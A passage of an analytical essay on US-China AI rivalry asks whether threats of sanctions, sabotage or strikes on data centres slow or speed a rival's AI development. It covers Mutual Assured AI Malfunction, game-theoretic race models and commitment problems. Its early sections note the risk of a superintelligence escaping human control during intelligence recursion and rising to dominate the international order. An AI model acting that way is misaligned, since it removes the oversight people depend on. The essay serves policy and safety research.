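# Do Threats Against a Rival's AI Development Slow It Down or Speed It Up?

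## The AI rivalry and the threats at issue

The United States and China lead the world in advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and much of the American policy debate treats their work as a race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how that view took hold. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence would far surpass people at nearly all such tasks.

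A state that fears a rival will develop advanced AI first can speed up its own work. It can also threaten the rival with sanctions, sabotage or bombing, in the hope of slowing it down. Here, the threatener is the state that makes such a threat, and the target is the rival. A target that believes the threat may slow down. It may also try to finish before the threatener acts, or move the work where the threatener can't see or reach it.

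Either the United States or China could make such threats or be the target of them. In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller expects Washington to want to deter attacks on American AI firms and Beijing to want to deter attacks on Chinese ones. He also says China's leaders may not want to stop American work at all if they expect to follow quickly, spy on the results and make better use of them.

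### Why a rival's AI might frighten a state

Most of the fear concerns a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist its holder. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which requires complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder must be able to keep getting its way across all levers of power indefinitely. Mueller lists several sources that believers in such an advantage have suggested: military and cyber power that nobody can withstand, defences that would stop even a nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's political system.

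Whether AI could deliver any of this is disputed. James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that a state could escape nuclear deterrence only with a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. Such a strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right without a realistic test beforehand, and the other side could add decoys or hide warheads in new places. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a lead in AI might be too small to give a state dominance. If successive levels of AI capability were numbered, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

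Leaders act on what they believe, so these doubts ease tensions less than one might expect. Mueller says leaders' expectations about AGI affect stability more than the actual rate of progress does. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls the technical possibility of a decisive advantage deeply uncertain, but predicts that security officials will worry about it more as AI advances.

American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart, which some writers take as evidence that neither country will pull decisively ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a short lead could become enormous through an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. The first state to achieve this could multiply its research effort. They say most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence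 at months to years. David Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks it could take days to weeks, which would leave a state making threats almost no time to notice and respond.

People would supervise very little of the work during a recursion, which raises a separate fear of loss of control, where the resulting system might not obey the state that built it. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence beyond human control could itself end up at the top of the international order. Even the builder's allies would have cause for alarm, since the builder might be unable to keep a sincere promise to use the technology peacefully.

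### From warnings to missiles

The milder threats are warnings and economic penalties. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that the United States commit to sanctions and diplomatic consequences for hostile acts against its AI industry, such as sabotage or the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system). Officials would follow a detailed, largely classified policy, while the public statement would be short and deliberately less specific. A state can also threaten to restrict a rival's supplies. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that powerful states could block the supply chain for the best AI hardware for months or years, and American export controls already restrict which chips China can buy.

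The threats then escalate to cyberattacks on data centres, physical sabotage, the assassination of researchers and finally missile strikes. Mueller includes all of these in the chapter and notes that states have used or contemplated nearly every one against nuclear programmes.

Think tanks now openly discuss the most severe threats. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a study by the former White House official Jacob Stokes. It examines how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China, without judging whether or when AGI will arrive. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the study's passages on what a state that had fallen behind could do. According to those passages, cyber sabotage "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", whereas missiles and bombs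 would be the final option and carry the greatest risk of escalation. TechRadar presents this as advice to bomb China, but the sentences it quotes only rank the options by danger. The article also mentions that Iranian missiles have already hit Amazon cloud data centres.

*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a furious commentary in the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times, equated talk of striking civilian infrastructure with terrorism and warned that such ideas could pass from CNAS into official policy. CNAS is a think tank with no military authority, but the commentary treated its list of options as something close to a threat.

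### Deterrence, compellence and related terms

Deterrence is a threat meant to keep the target from starting something. Compellence, a term the strategist Thomas Schelling coined, is a threat meant to make the target stop or undo something already under way. The proposal in *AI Security Priorities* is deterrence because a foreign government complies by leaving American model weights alone, and it need never admit that it had planned to steal them.

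Suppose instead that a Chinese company already has thousands of AI agents designing its next model, and Washington tells Beijing to switch them off within a week or lose the data centre. This threat is compellence, because the activity it forbids has already begun. To comply, Beijing must act by a deadline, in full view of its own public and of other states. It must give up work it has paid for, and it cannot pretend that it was going to stop anyway. If Washington had warned Beijing a year earlier never to let AI agents take over the research, the warning would have been deterrence, even though the company was already training models, because the agents had not yet taken over.

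Writers on AI usually call both of these deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja, for example, use the word for a plan that includes escalating measures against a state already pursuing superintelligence. The label can mislead, because the past success of threats in keeping states from starting something is weak evidence that threats will make them stop.

Mueller's chapter applies the standard distinction between threats of denial and threats of punishment. Denial makes the forbidden act fail, while punishment harms the target in some other way, even if the act succeeds. For example, a cyberattack that ruins a training run is denial, and a trade embargo imposed in response to the run is punishment. Mueller adds that denial discourages only attempts that use significant resources, since a state otherwise loses little by trying something that will probably fail. Frontier AI meets this condition because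 it requires billions of dollars of hardware.

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and a pre-emptive attack to get ahead of an assault it believes is imminent. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be lawful, while a merely preventive war usually is not. Bombing a data centre because its owner might dominate the world in three years is preventive, even if the attacker calls it pre-emptive.

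A threat can influence a target only if it is credible, meaning the target believes that the threatener can and will carry it out. Bluffers can make verbal threats too, so threateners look for a costly signal, an act that a bluffer would be unwilling to imitate. For instance, a leader might make a public commitment that would be politically ruinous to abandon.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for using threats in this way is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed it in March 2025. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation, and a reader can accept either without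 the other.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, any rival project that looks like a bid for AI dominance. The motive is mistrust. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise that a superintelligence would serve only peaceful ends. Sabotage is already feasible because frontier data centres are so large, and give off so much heat, that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most AI laboratories also have lax security, and the hardware supply chain is fragile. On this view, states do not have to adopt MAIM, because their ordinary interests will lead them to it.

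The recommendation is to make this situation less dangerous. States would agree on ladders of escalation, so that a small act of interference would serve as a warning before a large one. They would discuss red lines, the acts or capabilities that trigger a response, with intelligence recursion as the leading candidate. They would avoid hardening their facilities in ways that a rival could read as preparation to rush to superintelligence. In time, data centre inspections and checks on the location of chips would supplement spying as a way to monitor rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja present all this as a temporary arrangement, meant to last some years until states can move to a regime they can verify.

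MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name implies. Mutual assured destruction depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state disrupts a rival's project before it matures, and the target need not know who did it. In the terms given above, this is denial. Hendrycks and Khoja call it pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but an attack on a project that has not yet produced a weapon better fits the definition of prevention. They chose their term because they argue that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war and that sabotage in reply is self-defence.

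Critics dispute several parts of the scheme. Arnold (2025), *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, questions whether states can observe one another's progress well enough. Hendrycks and Khoja, defending the scheme, argue that even a rival that defies the threat will have to spend heavily on protecting its facilities, which leaves less for research. That follows if security and research compete for the same money, but a government frightened enough to enlarge the whole budget could pay for both.

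### What counts as acceleration

Acceleration means that AI development goes faster than it would have without the threat, which nobody can observe directly. For example, a target might double its computing power in the year after a threat. If its existing plans would have doubled it anyway, the threat changed nothing. If they would have tripled it, the threat slowed the target down, although an outsider would see only rapid growth.

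A target can react in several other ways that look like acceleration from outside. It can hide its work from the threatener, perhaps without changing pace. It can harden its facilities by protecting, dispersing or concealing them so that an attack does less damage, but this can slow the work by using up money and engineers. Cutting safety work is harder to classify. It counts as acceleration if skipping tests gets a developer to its next model sooner, but the developer may only be making up time lost to sanctions or sabotage.

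Safety work can also shrink without any foreign threat. In his chapter of the RAND collection, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage reports that companies sometimes used to hold new models back for many months, while the documents they now publish describe outside testing that lasts a few days to a few weeks. He attributes the change partly to more mature procedures and partly to competition between the companies.

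Racing that was already under way does not count as acceleration either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a state as racing if its main aim in frontier AI development is to speed up and reach AGI before others do. By that standard, Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, a Chinese crash programme that followed an American threat would at least depart from China's earlier course. An American surge after a Chinese threat would be harder to interpret, since American officials were already calling for a race. Neither surge would prove that the threat caused it, because a technical breakthrough or a rival's new model could have the same effect.

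### Why acceleration is feared, and the case for speed

A threat that speeds up a rival's AI development defeats its own purpose, because the system the threatener feared arrives sooner. It also leaves everyone less time to make that system safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) regard an all-out race to AGI as a serious security risk for the United States itself. Such a race is driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will keep an overwhelming advantage.

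Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the incentives as a game between two states:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

The numbers only rank the outcomes. Advocates of racing would put the result of a mutual race at 2 for each state, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower it to 1 to account for the risk of catastrophe. Each state still does better by racing whatever the other does, because 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. A state would do better to hold back against a racing rival only if a mutual race ranked below 0, as it might if it ended in human extinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore hope that states can influence what their rivals do, mainly through cooperation and perhaps through carefully designed deterrence.

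Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, takes nearly the opposite view of speed in "Racing Toward Clarity", her chapter of the RAND collection. She thinks the danger lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how capable a rival's systems are, what the rival intends or where its limits lie. States then assume the worst and arm against it, and may come to think it safer to strike early than to fall behind. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. She argues that faster AI development would shorten the ambiguous stage and give states fewer chances to misjudge each other. AGI might then help prevent such misjudgments by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or a round of sanctions.

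Kreps openly bases her argument on the assumption that there will be enough transparency for governments to follow one another's progress through published test results, the scale of computing and disclosures about models. A target that hurries because it fears sabotage has good reason to withhold this information, so a threat is unlikely to produce the kind of acceleration she defends. She also expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, which leaves a long ambiguous period that acceleration could shorten. Brundage predicts AI that outperforms people at almost every economically valuable computer task by the end of 2027, which would leave little to gain from going faster. The benefits of simulation are the most speculative part of her case, and Kreps concedes that errors in such systems could contribute to an escalation if leaders trusted the systems too much.

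## When a believed threat makes a rival speed up

Suppose a government believes a rival may attack its AI programme at any time before the programme produces superintelligence. The government could stop the programme, but the rival might then build its own superintelligence. The government could also continue at the same pace and accept the risk, or try to finish sooner, which would give the rival less time to attack.

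Finishing sooner is the sensible choice only if five things are true:

1. The target believes that the threatener may carry out the threat.
2. The target does not expect to be safe if it stops.
3. Finishing the project ends the danger of attack.
4. The target has speed in reserve, meaning that it can go faster than it otherwise would.
5. Going faster shortens the target's exposure to attack by more than it raises the chance of attack in the meantime.

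A target has no reason to change its plans if it thinks the threat is a bluff, and it can safely stop if it trusts the threatener to leave it alone afterwards. Even a target with that trust may not want to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues, who point out that a state that halts its AI development loses its programme, and would lose about as much in an attack. The other premises depend on what AI can do, how much slack the target has and how easily outsiders can see its work.

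### Whether finishing ends the danger

The best-known version of the argument comes from Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project on the race to AGI. Mazarr doubts that MAIM would deter anyone, because a side that reaches superintelligence before it is hit could then prevent the other side from attacking at all. He calls this a veto over the other side's strategy. If he is right, the threat lasts only until the target reaches superintelligence, and a target that is close to success has the most reason to press on.

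The veto requires a finished system that protects its owner almost at once. It would have to stop missiles and cyberattacks, or let its owner threaten retaliation terrible enough to deter any attack. Mazarr himself doubts that superintelligence will arrive like this, predicting later in the same essay that it will come in a thousand small steps and at different times in different fields. Many of its benefits would take years to appear, because scientists must validate discoveries and factories must make the goods. A state might then have superhuman programmers but ordinary air defences, leaving its data centres as easy to bomb as before.

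The two halves of the essay are compatible if the veto is an objection to MAIM on its own terms, since the people who proposed MAIM expect a sudden leap. The two halves cannot both be forecasts. If progress is gradual, the target gains little by rushing because there is no decisive endpoint to reach first, although the threatener also has less to fear. Mazarr adds that leaders who wrongly expect a sudden leap might still act on that belief. He sees little sign of it so far in Washington or Beijing, and says most reports describe Chinese experts as viewing the competition as gradual.

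A state that escapes attack by finishing its system may still face other dangers. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, describes three barriers to winning a race to superintelligence. A state must avoid or survive a war with its rivals, keep control of the system it builds, and prevent the people who run it from gaining unchecked power at home. Hurrying might get a state past the first barrier sooner, but it leaves less time to prepare for the other two. A leader who weighs all three therefore has less reason to hurry than one who considers only the risk of attack.

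Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics such as Rehman that the danger comes from the race itself. They expect states to sabotage bids for dominance with or without MAIM, so a state making such a bid would have reason to fear attack even if nobody threatened it. Rendall and colleagues expect the race to create other dangers by worsening existing tensions and making a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war. Withdrawing a threat against data centres would not change that.

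If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that Beijing already expects the United States to sabotage any bid for superintelligence, an official warning gives it little new reason to hurry. The warning might even reassure Beijing by making clear which activities are not at risk. But if Mazarr is right that Chinese experts see no decisive moment approaching, an American threat to attack would surprise Beijing and add to its fear.

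### Whether the target can go faster

A frightened government can speed up AI development only if it can remove something that is holding its developers back. A shortage of advanced chips is hard to fix quickly, and a state whose rivals have cut off new supplies may already be using every chip it can get.

Protecting a project can also use up the reserve. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed MAIM, considers a state that buries its data centres to shield them from hypersonic missiles. The total cost would be several hundred billion dollars, leaving less money for chips. If the project later needed ten times as many chips, refitting the underground site would be prohibitively difficult. This protection would probably slow the project down.

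Even a state that is short of chips can speed up. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that a country can always accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. For example, skipping a month of safety tests takes no extra hardware. A government could also tell companies to spend less computing power on customers and more on research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competing AI companies, assumes that companies in a race put half of their computing power into research. If that is roughly right, they could shift some of the other half to research by giving up revenue.

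A country that has chosen to develop AI slowly has more room to speed up than one that is already racing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several other American AI companies soon voiced support. If the companies do slow down, a foreign threat could persuade them or their government to abandon the slowdown. China may also have room to speed up, since Rendall and colleagues judge that it is not yet racing to superintelligence, but it would need the chips to do so.

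### Whether speed reduces exposure

A project that takes two years gives an attacker half as much time to strike as one that takes four. But a crash programme may be more likely to provoke an attack in any given month. It needs more chips, electricity and staff at once, and the threatener may interpret this activity as the bid for dominance it warned against.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, in which AI develops slowly because countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects. Countries may carry out some sabotage, but the threat alone could be enough to slow development. The scenario depends on projects being easy to see and damage, as they probably are while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips. It would no longer hold if developers learned to train frontier systems with far less hardware. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum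 also believe that the threat of cyberattack can keep leading developers from rushing ahead, but they warn that AI might eventually help developers build defences that reliably keep attackers out.

The target of a threat would have a much stronger reason to speed up if it could do so in secret. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) analyses when one of two states that have agreed to restrain their AI work would break the agreement. That decision depends heavily on the chance that the first state to defect wins the race that follows. The chance is close to one half if the other state notices at once, and may be much higher if the defector can build a lead before anyone notices.

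A threat that makes a state conceal its AI work can increase its incentive to break an agreement and race. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning the race is worth 2, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose also that an uncontrolled race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the other state notices the defection immediately, the defector has a 50 per cent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so defecting is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8, which is less than keeping the agreement. If secrecy raises that chance to 90 per cent, defecting is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44, which is more than keeping the agreement.

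### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how the premises fit together. Suppose a target values success at 100, being attacked at −40 and stopping at −30. Stopping has a negative value because a rival may come to dominate a state that has given up. At its normal pace, the target needs four years to finish. A fast programme takes two years but lowers the target's payoff by 15.

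Let λ be the attack rate, assumed to be constant, so that the chance of getting through *t* years without an attack is e^(−λ*t*). One attack ends the project, and finishing ends the danger. At normal pace, the target's expected payoff is

100e^(−4λ) − 40(1 − e^(−4λ)) = 140e^(−4λ) − 40.

For the fast programme it is 140e^(−2λ) − 55.

| Attack rate λ | Chance of attack within a year | Normal pace | Fast programme | Stopping | Best choice |
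|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 85 | −30 | Normal pace |
| 0.05 | 5% | 75 | 72 | −30 | Normal pace |
| 0.2 | 18% | 23 | 39 | −30 | Fast programme |
| 0.5 | 39% | −21 | −3 | −30 | Fast programme |
| 1 | 63% | −37 | −36 | −30 | Stopping |

The target keeps its normal pace while λ is below about 0.065, which is a 6 per cent chance of attack each year. Above that it speeds up, and it stops development only once λ passes about 0.86, or 58 per cent a year. A threat that raises the chance of attack from zero to 20 or 30 per cent a year therefore makes the target speed up when it was meant to slow it down.

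The target hurries over such a wide range of threats partly because stopping is nearly as bad as being attacked. If stopping involved no loss, the target would give up at λ ≈ 0.47, or 37 per cent a year. If stopping meant a loss of 40, as bad as an attack, no threat could make the target stop, which is the objection from Rehman and his colleagues in numerical form. The target would instead hurry until the yearly chance of attack reached about 65 per cent, then return to its normal pace because the fast programme would no longer improve its chances enough to justify the extra 15.

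Changing the other premises also changes the result:

- **No speed in reserve.** The target can only continue or stop. It stops once the yearly chance of attack passes about 48 per cent, which is lower than the 58 per cent needed when it can hurry, and it never accelerates.
- **An expensive crash programme.** If the fast programme costs more than 35 extra, it is worse than the normal pace at every attack rate.
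- **Danger that outlasts success.** Suppose a target that finishes in two years still faces attack until the end of the fourth year. The fast programme then yields 140e^(−4λ) − 55, which is always 15 less than the normal pace.
- **A fast programme that attracts attack.** If the normal pace carries an 18 per cent chance of attack each year, the fast programme is better only while its own yearly chance stays below about 25 per cent.

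The last case is probably the most important in practice, because a threatener watching for a crash programme might easily react more strongly than that.

### A threat against speed alone

So far the threatener has been about as willing to attack a project moving at normal pace as a fast one. It could instead threaten only the fast project and promise to leave the normal one alone. Suppose early success is worth 130, perhaps because the target would beat its rival. Without any threat, the target would then hurry, since hurrying yields 130 − 15 = 115 and going at normal pace yields 100.

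If the threatener attacks only fast programmes, the fast route is worth 170e^(−2λ) − 55, while the normal route is still worth 100. The target prefers its normal pace once λ exceeds about 0.046, which is a 4.5 per cent chance of attack each year. A threat against the whole programme would not return this target to its normal pace at any level, and would make it stop only when the yearly chance of attack reached about 62 per cent.

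The red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose at intelligence recursion would work similarly, since a rival could avoid sabotage by choosing less risky methods. That would remove the reason to hurry, because going faster would no longer get the rival out of danger.

The threatener must still be able to tell a fast programme from a normal one, and the target must trust it to do so. Suppose a fast programme carries a 10 per cent chance of attack each year. The target then chooses its normal pace only if the chance of a mistaken attack on a normal programme is below about 3 per cent a year. Poor intelligence could push the chance above that level, and the target would again be better off hurrying.

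These calculations also assume that the target compares probabilities calmly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when speed carries a penalty. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Players who won or tied could then suffer a setback, with a probability that rose with each unsafe choice they had made, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

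Players made unsafe choices about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. They responded more to their opponents. In the two fullest analyses, which covered 338 people, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had made one in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns after finding nothing in their planned comparisons, so other researchers would need to replicate the patterns before anyone could rely on them.

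The penalty in this experiment resembles a threat aimed at speed, since it falls only on the player who takes risks. But chance determined whether it was imposed, and no player threatened another. The results suggest that if the side making a threat also races ahead, it may undo the threat's effect, because the target will respond to its rival's actions as well as to the possible punishment.

### Why fear of disaster may not slow a race

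Economists and political scientists have used several mathematical models of AI races to study whether fear of a catastrophe that would hurt everyone, such as losing control of a superintelligence, could persuade states to hold back. The models discussed here include no threat of attack. Their results conflict, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what a state achieves by holding back. Those assumptions also determine how a threat would work.

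Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two states deciding when to deploy AGI. Let *V* be its value, *I* the cost of building it, π the probability that it is safe, and *D* the loss each state suffers if it is not. The state that deploys first is the leader, and the follower receives a share *S* of the value. Their payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
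- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

Each state prefers to lead when the first payoff is larger than the second. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels. The states therefore race whenever *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π), no matter how bad the disaster would be.

For instance, suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), and π = 0.5, *I* = 10 and *D* = 100. Each state wants to deploy first if AGI is worth more than 20, but deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if AGI is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the suicide region, where each state rushes to deploy a system that it expects to make it worse off. If the disaster is twice as bad (*D* = 200), the top of the region rises to 220 and the bottom stays at 20.

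The cancellation depends on the assumption that if the state waits, the rival will deploy with the same chance of disaster, so waiting saves nobody. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear stand-off, in which a state that refrains from striking first can expect to survive. In that case the damage from war does not cancel, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

The pressure to race grows if each state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Each may then feel obliged to deploy first to protect everyone, an effect Tan calls the saviour premium. In the same example, a state that gives its own system a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 45 per cent would race once AGI was worth 10, rather than 20. A greater fear of disaster would lower this threshold further, so warning such a state about the dangers of AI could make it speed up.

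A threat of attack differs from a shared disaster because it can harm the leader alone, so the harm does not cancel out. Tan studies one such harm, a financial penalty for deploying an unsafe system. When the winner takes everything, a penalty of *P* raises the racing threshold to (*I* + (1 − π)*P*) / π, so a penalty of 50 would raise it from 20 to 70 in the example. But Tan concedes that a state might willingly pay the penalty in exchange for total dominance. Mazarr argues that a state that has already won might also be able to prevent another state from punishing it. Sabotage that stops the project before it succeeds avoids this problem, which is a reason to prefer denial to punishment here.

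### Why self-interest may still favour a pause

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from different assumptions. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. There is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state wins. A state can therefore reduce the danger by pausing, and a worse catastrophe gives it more reason to do so. The "pause" is closer to slow and safe development than to a complete halt, because the model still produces a winner when both states choose it.

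They measure the cost of catastrophe against the value of a safe victory, which they set at 1. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Their equations then give three results:

- Below a cost of about 1.6, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to do whatever the other does, so both pausing and both racing are stable.
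- Above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

The middle range is wide because pausing alone accomplishes little. When one state pauses and the other races, the racing state wins 82 per cent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15 per cent to about 12 per cent, compared with zero if both pause.

We can add a threat of attack to this model as an expected penalty for racing. Suppose the harm from a catastrophe is 1, low enough that both states would normally race. A penalty of about 0.07 is enough to make a state pause if its rival is pausing, but it takes about 0.22, or three times as much, if its rival is racing. A state that slows its own work can therefore restrain its rival with a much smaller threat.

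The effect of a threat also depends on who is ahead. Suppose one state has a large enough lead to win 88 per cent of the time when both pause. With the other assumptions unchanged, it will pause whatever its rival does once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.4. The state that is behind keeps racing until the harm reaches about 3.6, because pausing would almost guarantee defeat. MAIM mainly concerns threats by a state that fears being left behind. Those threats would target the leader, which risks less by slowing down. A leader that threatened a lagging rival would be threatening a state with more reason to hurry.

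Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived harm of a catastrophe is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. This is weak evidence about what leaders would sacrifice, since a government gives up very little by signing a declaration. Tan points out that the race between America and China sped up during some of the same years, while experts were warning of the danger.

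### Expectations, timing and secrecy

Abraham and colleagues show that one model can produce both conclusions. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, and if either accelerates, both incur a shared loss *c*. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the second receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a probability *x* < 1/2 of finishing first.

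When its rival keeps to the baseline, a country gains by accelerating only if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than the shared loss *c*. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, *c* must be below 16. When the rival is already accelerating, both countries bear *c* whatever the country does, so *c* cancels out, as it does in Tan's model, and the country always accelerates. Tan says that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, while his own describes states that are already racing. A threat that convinces the target that its rival is accelerating could therefore weaken whatever restraint came from the fear of disaster.

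Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly between careful development and acceleration until AGI arrives. While AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, the countries care more about the ordinary profits from AI along the way, so they have reason to keep developing carefully if that earns more. As AGI gets closer, the final prize matters more. With the numbers above and a shared cost of 10, if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, careful development needs to earn only about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it needs to earn 6 more. If a country waits to threaten its rival until the rival is close to AGI, the rival will have much more to gain from pressing on.

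Neither country can respond to the other's restraint unless it can see it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that raise the risk of a shared disaster as they advance their technology, and suggest that the model may also apply to states. If both companies are rational and know it, and each can see immediately when the other stops, they race only up to a certain point. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both may keep going forever, which makes disaster certain. The same happens when each has too little trust that its rival is rational enough to stop.

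When trust is moderate, faster detection can tempt each company to wait for its rival to stop first. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection gets even faster. The effect of a threat therefore depends partly on how it changes each company's ability to see what its rival is doing. Sabotage threats that make a target hide its work would slow detection, making it harder for either side to stop.

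In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model companies that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. The only stable pattern they find is racing when the risk of disaster is low and pacing when it is high. At intermediate risk, either can last. Unlike in Tan's model, the leading company can reduce the danger by pausing until safety research catches up. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress for a time, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

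*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also finds that one-sided restraint has a limited effect. When one company adopts the pace that would be best for all the companies, its rivals slow down only part of the way to that pace. If the side making a threat slows its own work as an example, its rival may likewise slow down only partly.

Tan expects good monitoring to calm a race early on and to destabilise it near the end. While both states can see that neither is close to AGI, they have time for safety work. Once the trailing state sees that its rival is about to deploy, it may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence.

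## Whether stopping is safe: the assurance a threat needs

Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the threat "stop or I shoot" works only if the victim also believes an unspoken assurance, "and if you stop, I won't." A victim who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

A state told to stop its AI work needs a broader promise than the gunman's victim does. The threatener could spare the target's data centres but keep building its own AI, and dictate terms once it was far ahead. It could also return with a larger demand, having learned that the target gives way.

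Writers on AI deterrence have paid more attention to the threat than to the promise that a target will be safe if it obeys. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of superintelligence, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. They concern the red line, the deterrer's capability and will, the potency of the threat, and the target's responsiveness to costs and benefits. No condition deals directly with what happens to a target that obeys. The closest requires the threat to outweigh the target's potential net gains from defiance, which are larger if obeying would leave it at its rival's mercy.

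### Why a sincere promise can fail

James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) starts from the fact that war is costly, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is that no higher authority can hold a state to its word. Robert Powell developed this idea in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006). Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

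1. Two states are evenly enough matched today that each could badly hurt the other.
2. One of them, the leader, is about to build a superintelligence that its rival could not resist.
3. The leader promises never to exploit this advantage, and both states would prefer peace on those terms to a war now.
4. Once the leader has the advantage, it would gain by breaking the promise, and the rival could no longer punish it.
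5. The rival foresees this and gives the promise little weight.
6. The rival therefore attacks while it still can, or races to catch up, and both states end up worse off than if the promise had been binding.

This sequence can occur without anyone lying or misjudging anything. The leader may mean its assurance, and the rival may know that, but neither can be sure what the leader will want once nothing restrains it.

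How fast power shifts strongly affects whether a rival fights. Suppose a leader and a rival compete over influence worth 100 a year for ten years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning all of it and each loses 100 in the war, so fighting is worth 400 to each. Sharing the influence equally would give each 500. But if the rival will be helpless from next year, the leader can reliably offer it only this year's 100, so the rival does better by fighting.

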